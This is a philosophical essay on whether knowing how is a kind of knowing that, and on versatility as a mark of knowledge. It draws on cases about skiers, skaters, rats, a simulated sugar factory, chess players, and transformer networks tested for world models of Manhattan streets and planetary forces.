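Stanley and Williamson's "Knowing How" (2001) revived intellectualism, the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Its main argument comes from grammar, and Barker's *Knowing How and Being Able* (2024) illustrates it with everyday sentences. Sam knows where to see a movie if he knows a fact that answers the question, such as that he can see one at the Music Box Theater. Kristen knows when the movie starts if she knows that it starts at six. Likewise, Tiffany knows how to pull an espresso if she knows a fact that answers the question "How can she pull an espresso?" She need not be able to describe the method, because she may express the fact by saying "This is a way" as she does it.

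It seems too weak to say that a person knows how to do something if she knows that some particular way of doing it is a way for her to do it. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, so he now knows that this way of swimming is a way for him to swim, but he would still sink if he fell into the pool.

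Stanley and Williamson reply that people can know the same fact in different ways. In their example, John looks into a mirror, mistakes it for a window, and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. He believes that the man's trousers are on fire but not that his own are, because he doesn't realize that he is the man. In their terms, he thinks of himself under a "demonstrative mode of presentation" and not a first-personal one. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the way of swimming as something he can point to, whereas a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation".

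Many philosophers find this notion of a practical way of thinking obscure. John Koethe worries that it presupposes know-how, since the obvious way to explain thinking of swimming practically is to say that one thinks of it as people who know how to swim do. Stanley later tried to do without the notion. He suggested that the beginner knows only that he could swim that way after training, but needs to know that he can swim that way with his body as it is now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who forgets how she swims while her body stays the same. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her that she can still do that in her present physical state. She believes this, and it is true, but she would drown if she tried to swim.

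Carlotta Pavese has done the most to explain practical modes of presentation, which she compares to computer programs. A program breaks a complex task into the smallest operations that the machine can already carry out and specifies how to combine them. A swimmer who represents swimming practically would likewise break it down into movements she can already make. The beginner by the pool has no such breakdown of what he sees. On this proposal, anyone who represents a task practically is able to do it. Intellectualists can then explain why the beginner does not know how to swim, but their explanation makes ability necessary for know-how, and their best-known example was supposed to show that it isn't necessary.

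### The ski instructor and the skater

Stanley and Williamson credit Jeff King with the example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complex stunt without being able to do it herself. In John Bengson and Marc Moffett's later, more detailed version, the instructor is Pat, who has taught ski stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them. He is considered the best at what he does, and several of his students have won medals at international competitions. Bengson and Moffett also mention the quintuple salchow, a figure-skating jump with five full turns in the air. To their knowledge nobody had landed one, but they see no reason why a person could not know how to do it. They allow that for some activities, such as finding the next whole number after a given one, knowing how to do it does seem to require being able to do it.

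Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright asked 190 people about Pat's story in a survey published in 2009. Barker reports that 81% of them judged that Pat knew how to perform the stunts but was unable to do them.

*One More Twist* (2019) summarises a case from the same survey in which someone has an ability but seems to lack the know-how. Irina, a novice skater, is wrong about what a salchow is. Unknown to her, she also has a neurological abnormality that alters both her movements and her sense of them. Whenever she tries to do a salchow by her mistaken method, the abnormality makes her do it correctly. The vast majority of respondents judged that she was able to do the jump but did not know how.

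Together, the two results suggest that ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for know-how. But they are evidence about how people use an English phrase, which may cover more than one thing. Fridland finds it obvious that a gymnastics coach who cannot perform a move on the beam does not know how to do it, and thinks the survey missed nuances in how one might word the question. Farkas (2018), in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality*, tried Pat's case in her native Hungarian, which has two constructions where English has one. The construction that suggests knowledge of a method seemed true of him, and the one that attaches an infinitive to "know" seemed false. French and Italian speakers told her that their infinitive construction also implies ability, so it would not fit Pat.

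Barker thinks that Pat's case doesn't support the theory it was meant to illustrate. Stanley and Williamson distinguish between knowing how one could do something and knowing how one could do it oneself, and they define know-how in terms of the second. If Pat cannot do the stunts because of severe arthritis, then no way of doing them is a way for him to do them, so he cannot know that one is. He knows how a skier could do the stunts, which is what his students pay to learn. Barker seems right about this, and his point weakens the claim that intellectualists can explain Pat's case better than their opponents can. Bengson and Moffett's theory, which treats know-how as a kind of understanding, looks more promising for explaining the case, though Barker argues that it too can credit Pat with know-how only by accepting serious drawbacks.

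Irina's case raises a different difficulty. Respondents may have denied that she knew how to do the jump because she was wrong about her method, or because a neurological fault caused her to land it. But the chicken-sexer who thinks he uses sight when he actually uses smell is also wrong about his method, and many people would still say that he knows how to sort chicks. If so, a false belief about one's own method does not always rule out know-how, and Irina's neurological fault may matter more than her mistake.

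### Three attempts to combine ability and understanding

Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, argues that each side has mistaken one part of know-how for the whole. On his account, knowing how to do something is being able to do it well because one is guided by an understanding of what that takes. This understanding includes knowing at least a few facts, such as that a certain step is needed or that another will normally be enough. Pat lacks know-how in this sense because he has the understanding but not the ability. Irina also lacks it, because although she has the ability, her understanding is wrong and does not guide her to success.

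Löwenstein also rejects the reverse reduction, of factual knowledge to know-how. Stephen Hetherington defends this reduction, holding that knowing a fact consists in knowing how to do things like assert it accurately and base decisions on it. Löwenstein objects that exercising this know-how would require understanding its standards, and so knowing further facts, which Hetherington would have to treat as more know-how. Löwenstein concludes that neither kind of knowledge reduces to the other, although nobody can have one without the other.

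Farkas argues that people use "knowing how" too loosely for any single theory to fit every use. A news story, for example, can credit ants with knowing how to treat their own infections. She instead asks whether there is an achievement that resembles knowledge of facts but aims at success in action instead of truth. Her answer is practical knowledge, an ability to succeed reliably that a person has developed or refined by reflecting on how to succeed. Most people learn to swim by attending to their movements and trying to improve them, whereas turtles swim and circus bears ride bicycles without such reflection. An experienced swimmer may no longer think about her arms, but she still has practical knowledge because she reflected on her movements while learning.

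Another of Farkas's cases shows how her account differs from the view that know-how is merely ability. Charlie asks a stranger how to change an unusual light bulb. The stranger knows nothing about light bulbs and makes up instructions that happen to be right. Charlie can now change the bulb whenever he tries. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows how to do it. Farkas says he has the ability but not yet practical knowledge. Because she chose to describe an achievement unique to mature human beings, her account cannot be used as evidence that animals lack every kind of know-how.

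Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, is still an intellectualist, but he holds that when a person knows how to do something, the fact they know is partly about ability. He imagines that the pianist Rachmaninov has permanently damaged a finger and can no longer play his Third Piano Concerto. Rachmaninov remembers perfectly how he used to play it, and it seems true that he still knows how. But if he is choosing the programme for a tour next month, it seems true that he knows how to play only his Preludes. If he later mastered the concerto with four fingers on that hand, people would say that he had relearned how to play it, which would make little sense unless he had in some way stopped knowing how.

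Boylan finds the same double meaning in other phrases. If a stranger asks a resident at midnight where to buy a newspaper, the resident can truthfully say "I don't know, all the shops I know of are shut", or "I do know, but unfortunately they're all shut". The first answer is true given all the actual facts, and the second is true if the closing times are set aside. Similarly, "knowing how" can mean knowing how one is able to do something as things are, or how one could have been able to do it if certain facts, such as an injury, had been different. Rachmaninov has know-how only in the second sense. The same is true of the ski instructor, provided that her own body could do what she teaches if it were fit.

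According to Boylan, this account needs no practical mode of presentation, because being able to do something already requires knowledge as well as a suitable body. He denies that Mary is able to swim after her memory loss, since she would drown if someone threw her into the pool. The beginner at the poolside isn't able to swim either, however fit he is. Boylan replaces a puzzling way of knowing one fact with ordinary knowledge of many facts. The proposal works only if people who can swim or cycle have all that knowledge, and skills learned by trial and error are a test of whether they do.

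### Learning by trial and error alone

Imagine two children, Mia and Leo, who teach themselves to ride a bike. Mia notices that she wobbles less when she goes faster, so she starts pushing off harder. Leo gets back on each time he falls. His movements gradually improve, but he never notices what has changed. By the end of the summer they ride equally well.

Neither child learned by drill in Ryle's sense, because each attempt changed the next. But an automatic mechanism could also adjust itself after each failure, so this alone does not show that either child applies a standard. Mia clearly does, since she judges her attempts and changes her method accordingly. Leo at least knows that falling off counts as failure, though he may not know what he does to prevent it.

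Stanley and Williamson treat knowing how as knowledge of facts, but they don't require Leo to be able to explain how he rides. While riding, he can think "This is a way for me to ride", and if he knows this under a practical mode of presentation, he knows how to ride.

Löwenstein thinks know-how requires understanding, and that understanding an activity is more than a disposition to correct one's shortcomings in it. The digestive system corrects its own shortcomings, he points out, yet nobody thereby knows how to digest food. By this standard, if Leo's balance improved in the same blind way, he has acquired an ability but not know-how. He would gain know-how if he came to understand something about what riding requires, even just that he must keep moving, and that understanding guided how he rode.

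On Farkas's account, Mia has practical knowledge, while Leo is closer to the circus bear. It is less clear whether Leo could gain practical knowledge later. Farkas allows that Charlie might gain it by using his instructions for a while and realising that they are right. She also says that reflecting on an ability one already has, such as raising a finger, is not enough if the reflection adds nothing to the ability. Charlie could already change bulbs perfectly well before he reflected, so it is hard to see why his case should differ from raising a finger.

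Boylan compares a person who cannot cycle with an identical twin who has just learned. Their bodies are the same, and he attributes the difference to facts the twin has learned through practice, such as that she has to push off at a certain speed to stay balanced. This describes Mia well. Leo, like other cyclists, keeps his balance partly by steering towards the side to which he is falling, but he might sincerely deny doing so. Boylan could say that Leo knows this without being aware of it, but he would then have to explain what makes it knowledge and not just a well-adjusted reflex. Boylan also says that a person may be able to do basic actions, like lifting an arm, just by doing them, and he could say the same of Leo's cycling. Leo would then know how to cycle merely because he knows that he can cycle by cycling, and anyone who had noticed that they could do something would know how to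 do it.

A new bicycle might reveal a difference between the children that the summer's riding did not. If it wobbles at low speed, Mia has a reason to try going faster, while Leo can only repeat his old movements and learn by falling again. With reversed handlebars, Mia would probably fall too, even after working out which way to turn them.

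## Versatility: one piece of knowledge, many uses

Ryle remarked in *The Concept of Mind* that "know" signifies abilities to do "not things of one unique kind, but things of lots of different kinds". Mia can use what she noticed about speed and wobbling when she rides, but also to tell Leo to pedal harder, refuse to race him at walking pace, or guess why the boy ahead of her is swerving as he climbs a hill. Leo's skill does little more than keep him upright. If versatility marks knowledge, we can test for it by asking people to apply what they have learned to a new task.

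### Acting in the light of a fact

If knowing a single fact consists of abilities to do many different things, it is hard to say what makes those abilities one piece of knowledge. Peter Geach raised a similar worry in 1957. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, sets out an answer that John Hyman and Michael Kremer find in Ryle. On their reading, to know a fact is to be able to act, think or feel in the light of it. Someone who knows that the ice is thin can keep to the edge, fetch a rope or feel afraid, and these responses share a reason, which is that the ice is thin.

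The word "because" can introduce a person's own reason or another kind of explanation. Suppose a skater called Edmund stops skating because he is drunk. He may have fallen over, in which case his drunkenness explains why he stopped, whatever he thinks about it. Or he may have realised that he was drunk and stopped for that reason. Hyman's claim is about a person's own reasons. He holds that nobody can do something for the reason that the ice is thin unless they know that it is thin.

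Jennifer Hornsby supports this with another story about Edmund. A friend who is normally reliable tells him that the ice in the middle of the pond is dangerously thin, so he keeps to the edge. The friend has no idea how thick the ice is and just wants to keep Edmund away from the middle, but the ice there happens to be thin. Hornsby concludes that the thin ice still does not explain why Edmund kept to the edge. He did so because of what his friend told him, and his friend would have said the same if the ice had been a foot thick.

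Edmund's belief is nevertheless versatile, since he could use it to warn his sister, call off a race or win a bet. A true belief can serve as many ends as knowledge does, so a lack of versatility cannot explain why Edmund doesn't know. At most, versatility helps to distinguish both knowledge and belief from mere dispositions to respond, and something else has to distinguish knowledge from a belief that is true by luck.

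Versatility may also be only a usual effect of knowledge. Longworth compares Ryle with an Oxford predecessor, John Cook Wilson, who held that to know a fact is to be able to bring it to conscious awareness. Aristotle had likened knowledge to sight, which makes nothing itself but lets people act on what they see. On Cook Wilson's view, Mia uses two capacities when she advises Leo, one for bringing the fact to mind and another for acting on whatever reasons she has in mind. Longworth finds nothing in Ryle that settles the matter. But if Cook Wilson was right, a person can know something and fail to use it. Someone who cannot recall a colleague's name at a party cannot greet her by it, but he probably still knows it, since it may come back to him on the way home. One failure at a new task is therefore weak evidence of ignorance.

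Longworth also discusses an objection that Williamson made to Hyman, adapting it to the case of someone indoors who has not noticed that it is raining. She can take an umbrella because it is raining, since she only has to glance out of the window, but she does not yet know that it is raining. A natural reply is that until she looks, she does not have this ability, only the ability to acquire it. This matters for tests of versatility, because a person who is allowed to look things up can answer many questions without having known the answers.

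### The rat and the poison

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans used an example about poison to explain how a belief differs from a disposition, which Wright (1986) presents in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food will avoid it and anything that looks or smells like it. People casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person who believes this can avoid the food, keep it from her family, or feed it to them if she wants them dead. She can take a small dose to get out of an appointment, or a little more each day to build up resistance. What she does with the belief depends on her other beliefs and on what she wants. The rat only avoids the food, so in Evans's view, saying that it has a "belief" adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and it now avoids it. Wright says he would begin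 to think differently about a rat that moved the food to a rival's feeding place or slipped some into the experimenter's tea.

John Campbell objects that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, serves very few projects. Wright replies that a person who knows the plot can recount it, lie about it, keep quiet or deny it sarcastically, depending on whom she is with and what she wants from them. This seems right, and it makes Evans's test easier to apply, because we can do so without counting projects. We only need to change what the person wants, or something else she believes, and see whether her behaviour changes in a way that makes sense.

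Evans was mainly concerned with the idea that people know the rules of their own language. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald", which make a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately, while another might have learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, so their performance is identical. Evans thought we could tell them apart by how they gain and lose understanding. The speaker who learned words will understand a sentence she has never heard if she has met both its parts, and if an injury destroys her grasp of one name, she will stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

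Even so, Evans denied that the word-learner has beliefs about the rules she follows. The state underlying her grasp of a name helps her understand sentences containing it, and he thought it did nothing else for her. He called this tacit knowledge and took it to be a kind of disposition. "Transfer" can mean succeeding with new cases of the same task or using what underlies that success for other purposes, and on Evans's account the word-learner can do only the first.

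### States cut off from general inference

Stephen Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), drew a similar distinction across all of psychology. Beliefs often result from earlier states that are not beliefs, which Stich called subdoxastic. When someone sees that one cup is nearer than another, for example, her visual system has registered a small difference between the images in her two eyes. She believes the cup is nearer but has no belief about the size of the difference. Stich argued that beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, are accessible to consciousness and have what he called inferential integration, meaning that they can combine with a person's other beliefs to yield new ones.

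His best-known illustration concerns Noam Chomsky, who holds that speakers unconsciously know grammatical rules. Suppose a student's mind contains some rule R, and she also believes that if R is a rule of her language, Chomsky is mistaken. Anyone who believed this, and also believed that R is a rule of her language, would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The student does not, because her reasoning about linguistics cannot draw on whatever holds R in her mind.

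Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, thinks that Evans and Stich underrate what speakers do. In one example, David wants to tell Natalia, who also speaks Spanish, that they should shop for a surprise present for Jane, who is sitting beside them. He says in English that they should go to the market and look for a "regalo". He chooses the word because it means "gift", because Natalia knows this and Jane doesn't, and because a whole sentence in Spanish would be rude and suspicious. His knowledge of one word's meaning combines with several other beliefs and a wish not to offend to guide his choice. Speakers seem to use their knowledge of sentence structure in the same way. Someone who notices that "John saw the man with binoculars" is ambiguous may pause at the right place to make clear who had the binoculars, though she could not state the rule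 that creates the ambiguity.

Waights Hickman concedes that such knowledge is useful only in speaking and understanding, but she does not think this disqualifies it. A chess player's unspoken grasp of how to force checkmate with two bishops is useful only in chess, because that is what it is about. She also replies that following R differs from believing that R is a rule of one's language, and that only the belief would lead the student to the conclusion about Chomsky. This reply has some merit, but it also weakens Stich's test, since almost any failure to draw an inference could be explained by the knowledge being implicit.

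The test has trouble with conscious beliefs as well. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is ready to judge that a grammatical principle is true, and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but is not inclined to draw the conclusion. It is more natural to call this person a poor reasoner than to deny that she believes the principle. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues more generally that the states people express in words meet standards like integration only imperfectly, while their unspoken states meet them better than philosophers tend to assume. Both points suggest that versatility comes in degrees and that no sharp line divides beliefs from subdoxastic states.

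Evans also proposed a condition on thought called the Generality Constraint. If someone can think that Anna is tired and that Ben is hungry, she must also be able to think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tired. In general, a person who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, that *b* is *F*, and so on for other properties and things. The constraint concerns the reuse of a thought's parts, whereas versatility concerns the uses of a complete thought. Philosophers dispute how strict the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* rejects two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one.

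In *Making Sense of Animals*, Susan Hurley argued that animals need not meet Evans's constraint to have reasons for what they do. Information that satisfies the constraint gives its owner conceptual abilities, but even if reasons for belief require such abilities, reasons for action may not. An experiment that Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson published in 1995 suggests how uneven an animal's abilities can be. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and the experimenters gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining dish to the one that had pointed. The animals kept pointing to the larger amount, and so kept getting the smaller. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals, which these chimpanzees had learned to read, they pointed to the smaller number. They could act on the rule as long as the food was out of sight. Applied strictly, Evans's constraint would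 count their failure with the sweets against them, although hungry people may also choose less well when they can see food.

### A rat that changes its mind about sugar

Evans assumed that a rat can use its bad experience with a food only to avoid that food. In the same year, 1981, the Cambridge psychologists Adams and Dickinson published an experiment that bears on this assumption. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, they trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. The rewards may have given such a rat a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever, or the rat may have learned that pressing brings this food and press because it wants the food. Both accounts predict the same behaviour during training.

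To separate them, the experimenters made the food unattractive while keeping the rats away from the lever. They let the rats eat sugar pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate far fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group were also made ill, but not in connection with the pellets. All the rats could then press the lever again, but no pellets came, so they could not learn afresh that pressing now led to something unpleasant. A rat acting only from habit should press as much as before, while one that knows what the lever delivers can combine that knowledge with its new dislike and press less. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets did press less than the comparison group.

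So the rats used what they had learned about pellets to decide about a lever that had never made them ill. This goes beyond the simple shunning in Evans's example, although the rats' only desires are still to get good food and avoid bad. In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the same treatment. Practice had made their pressing more habitual and less responsive to the value of the pellets. Someone who watched only the training sessions would have had no reason to rate one group above the other.

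Later experiments by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine complicate this picture. They gave thirsty rats sugar solution for pressing a lever, then made them ill once after drinking it. The rats pressed less only if they had since tasted the solution again, as if they had to drink it to find out that they no longer liked it. Robert Rescorla, by contrast, found a reduction in rats that had not tasted the food again. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) proposed an explanation and tested it on rats that had to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats received an illness-inducing injection right after drinking the solution, and eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the solution. The next day, with no solution on offer,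 the rats injected right away performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, in which all the rats became ill right after drinking, those that had since tasted the solution again also performed the first action less.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The action nearest the reward responds directly to the expected outcome, while the earlier one depends on the value the rat has itself experienced. If that is right, the same bad experience changes the later action but not the earlier one. The rat can use its information about sugar for more than one response, but not freely for every decision to which it is relevant. Asking only whether the rat "knows" that the sugar is bad would miss this, the most informative part of the result.

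### Running a sugar factory

People can also become good at a task without gaining much that they can use elsewhere. In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent published an experiment in which volunteers managed an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. In each round a volunteer chose a number of workers and then saw how much sugar the factory produced. The aim was to keep production at 9,000 tons. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P is production in thousands of tons, the program used the rule

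new P = 2W − previous P

and then added a small random error. The rule is simple but hard to spot, because the same workforce gives different results depending on the round before. Leaving out the error, a manager who starts at 6,000 tons and hires 900 workers gets 12,000. If she keeps the same workforce, she gets 6,000, then 12,000 again, and so on.

Volunteers got better at controlling the factory with practice, but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. An explanation of how to control it improved their answers but not their control. These results concern what people can put into words, and someone may have versatile knowledge that they cannot express. A more direct test of versatility is to give a trained manager a new situation. In 1995, Zoltán Dienes and Richard Fahey asked people which workforce they would choose in particular states of the factory. When the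 rule was as hard to spot as this one, people did well in states they had already handled successfully but showed little sign of success in new ones. Remembering which choices had worked in which states would be enough to explain this. Such memory is a narrow skill, whereas someone who had worked out the rule could have dealt with any state, or with a new production target.

Other implicit learning, which is learning without awareness of what one has learned, transfers better. In the 1960s Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that followed hidden rules about which letter could come after which. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed the rules. They did much better than chance, though they could say little about how. In 1969 he reported that people who had memorised one set of strings learned further strings almost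 as easily when he replaced every letter with a different one and kept the rules, but did worse when he kept the letters and changed the rules.

Reber thought that his volunteers had learned the abstract structure. Lee Brooks and John Vokey offered a more modest explanation in 1991. A person who remembers TXXXT may accept RKKKR because it has the same pattern of repeats, without having learned any rule. Later experiments often found that changing the letters lowers people's scores but leaves them above chance, which fits either explanation. Transfer to new letters shows that people learned something beyond the letters themselves, though not necessarily the rules, and the new task still involved handling strings.

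### Putting a number on it

Experiments like these suggest a simple measure. Test someone on a task, test them again on variants of it that anyone who understood the task should manage, and work out how much of the original score they keep:

retained share = average score on the variants ÷ score on the original task

In an invented example, two programs guide delivery vans from a town's railway station to its hospital, and each gets 98 out of 100 vans to the right place. A tester then tries four variants, with 100 vans each. She rewords the order to ask for "the infirmary", reverses the trip, changes the destination to a pharmacy near the hospital, and closes the bridge that vans usually cross.

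| Test | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Original trip | 98 | 98 |
| Reworded | 97 | 96 |
| Reversed | 95 | 12 |
| New goal | 96 | 30 |
| Usual route blocked | 94 | 9 |
| Average of the four variants | 95.5 | 36.75 |
| Retained share | about 0.97 | about 0.38 |

The programs are equally reliable on the original trip, but when the task changes, A keeps nearly all of its success and B loses most of it. B probably has something like a fixed list of turns, and A something more like a map. The separate scores support this better than the average does, because they show that B copes with new words but fails whenever a van has to take different turns, as a program with a fixed list would.

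The retained share can also mislead because it doesn't measure how good a system was to begin with. A program that gets only 20 vans out of 100 to the right place in every test has a perfect retained share of 1. Guessing also distorts the share. On a true-or-false test a guesser scores about 50, so a system that fell from 98 to 50 would appear to keep half its ability when it might have none left. The usual remedy is to subtract the guessing score from both figures before calculating the share. A score of 12 on such a test would be far worse than guessing, most likely because the system was still giving answers that suited the original task.

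Above all, the result depends on which variants the tester chooses, which is the same difficulty Brandom raised about the barns. If the tester adds ten more rewordings and B scores 96 on each, B's retained share rises from 0.38 to about 0.81, although the program has not changed.

### Narrow experts and broad stores

Experiments on chess players suggest that experts may be less versatile than we would expect if versatility marks knowledge. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed players a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in 1996 and found that strong players usually keep an advantage on random positions, though a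 much smaller one.

The usual explanation is that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember a whole group as easily as a beginner remembers one piece. Random positions contain few such groups. The master's memory for positions is therefore narrow, but her knowledge of chess is broad enough for her to play, teach, annotate other people's games and spot a cheat. People don't learn chess to memorise scattered pieces, so the random board tests something her knowledge is not for, just as a shopping trip would if it were used to test David's grasp of binocular sentences. Waights Hickman adds that people's explicit beliefs can have lasting gaps. A student may still believe two mathematical statements even if she never sees what follows from them, however much her teacher helps.

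Breadth without knowledge is easier to imagine. A library contains answers to questions about cookery, law and the moons of Jupiter, but nobody thinks the library knows them. Ned Block's imaginary look-up machine, which would hold a conversation entirely from stored replies, is an extreme case. If versatility meant only success at many tasks, a large enough store of answers would be versatile.

But the definition is about one piece of knowledge with many uses, and a store of prepared answers may have a separate entry for each use. Evans's two speakers differ in this way, although both understand all hundred sentences. One can often tell which arrangement a system has by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. A taxi driver who learns that the bridge is closed will change her route to the hospital, her estimate of the fare and her advice on where to live. In such a store, someone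 would have to find and correct each entry that mentions the bridge. Adams and Dickinson ran the same kind of test when they changed how much the rats valued the pellets and then looked for an effect on lever-pressing. A system that passes uses at least some of its information in more than one place. The test does not settle how far that amounts to understanding, since a spreadsheet also updates a hundred cells when someone corrects one.

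Waights Hickman, in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, considers an argument that versatility belongs especially to knowing how, because someone who knows how to do something can cope with endless unforeseen situations, and no finite list of facts could cover them all. She replies that knowledge of plain facts is just as versatile. Anyone who learns that the bridge is closed can use that fact to answer questions she had not thought of, and if she could not do this to some degree, people would doubt that she really knew it. This seems correct, and it means that a versatility test cannot show whether Anna's baking rests on facts or on a trained eye.

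### Which changes should not matter

The tester with the delivery vans decided that reversing the trip should make no difference, but it does if the town has many one-way streets. The way back from the hospital is then a different route, and a visitor who had learned only the way there could fail to find it without any defect in what she knew. Similarly, most people know the alphabet, but few can recite it backwards at normal speed. They can work out which letter comes before Q by running through the few letters leading up to it in the usual order, so whether they pass a test of reciting backwards depends on how long they have.

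As with Ben's oven dial, the task determines which changes should not matter, and a tester can settle the task by asking what somebody claims the person or system knows. If the claim is that program B knows the way from the station to the hospital, rewording the order is a fair test, but closing the bridge may not be. If the claim is that B knows the town, all four variants are fair, and B fails three of them. A system's maker has an incentive to claim that it knows the town but test only the trip to the hospital. A buyer can guard against this by asking for the claim in writing and choosing the variants herself before anyone has seen the scores. She could also try the same variants on people who clearly have the knowledge, such as local taxi drivers. If they fail a variant too, a program's failure on it is a poor reason to call the program narrow.

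## Versatility tests on learned systems

Researchers have run tests much like the imaginary delivery-van example on real networks. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that learns from taxi routes also learns the map of the city.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on routes based on New York taxi records. Each route listed the starting intersection, the destination, and then the turns as compass directions. The networks had to predict the next direction. They never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

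One network learned from the shortest routes between places, a second from routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. When the researchers asked for routes between new pairs of places, at least 96% of each network's routes were drivable. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. In a version of Connect Four where each of the seven columns holds a thousand discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will almost always make a legal move because the columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences of turns. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, any sequence of turns that can follow one can also follow the other. The random-walk network treated such pairs alike only half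 the time, and the other two did so 10% and 5% of the time.

The researchers also forced the taxis to make detours. At each turn there was a fixed chance that they would replace the network's choice with the legal turn it had rated least likely, always leaving some way to reach the destination. Vafa and colleagues report these shares of valid routes:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on routes for varying traffic | Trained on random walks |
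|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about forty steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of the trips. About a third of the trips failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made the first network fail. The network resembles the guide who has only a right opinion about the road to Larissa and does well until something forces him off it.

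The random-walk network is harder to judge. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted its routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They then took correct routes, added random mistakes at the network's error rate, and drew a map from those. This second map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that occasional slips from a correct map could not explain the network's errors.

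Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the network's internal activity. They averaged the activity for each intersection and used the resulting patterns to read the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was correct at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, which it never did without the replacement.

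According to Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk network has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. This happened mostly when a ride had gone on for a long time and the destination was still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. The signal for the current intersection grew weak, and patterns for other intersections interfered. When the researchers kept the right signal strong, success on rides with detours rose from 63% to 72%, so a better position signal prevented only some of the failures.

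They did not find a comparable map in the network trained on shortest routes. Only 13% of intersections passed the same reading test, although the original study, using a different method, had read the right intersection in 91% of examples. None of this network's rides with detours succeeded in the new tests either. The original verdict therefore still seems right for the networks trained on efficient routes. These networks may have lacked variety in their training, since a network trained only on efficient routes rarely has to recover from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificial games coped with forced moves and one trained on championship games failed at once.

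### From planets to forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later found a law of force that explains the ellipses and also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

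Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already relied on this law should need only a few examples to learn to report the force. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a small set of examples. They supplied the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and the network's answers for the other points were poor.

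They then repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and not on distance. When the researchers instead used a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information to recover the law with a method that used the right quantities.

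In the networks' favour, the study also found that training transformers to predict Othello moves helped them with new questions about the board, even though they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When fine-tuned to identify which player had more pieces, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. The earlier training had given it something it could reuse, even if this was not a full picture of the board.

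In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three general language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems. They supplied the size of the force at ten positions and asked for the rest, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the estimates were poor. These models can recite Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. A physics student who had to guess what an unlabelled column of numbers meant might have the same difficulty. All three companies have since released stronger models.

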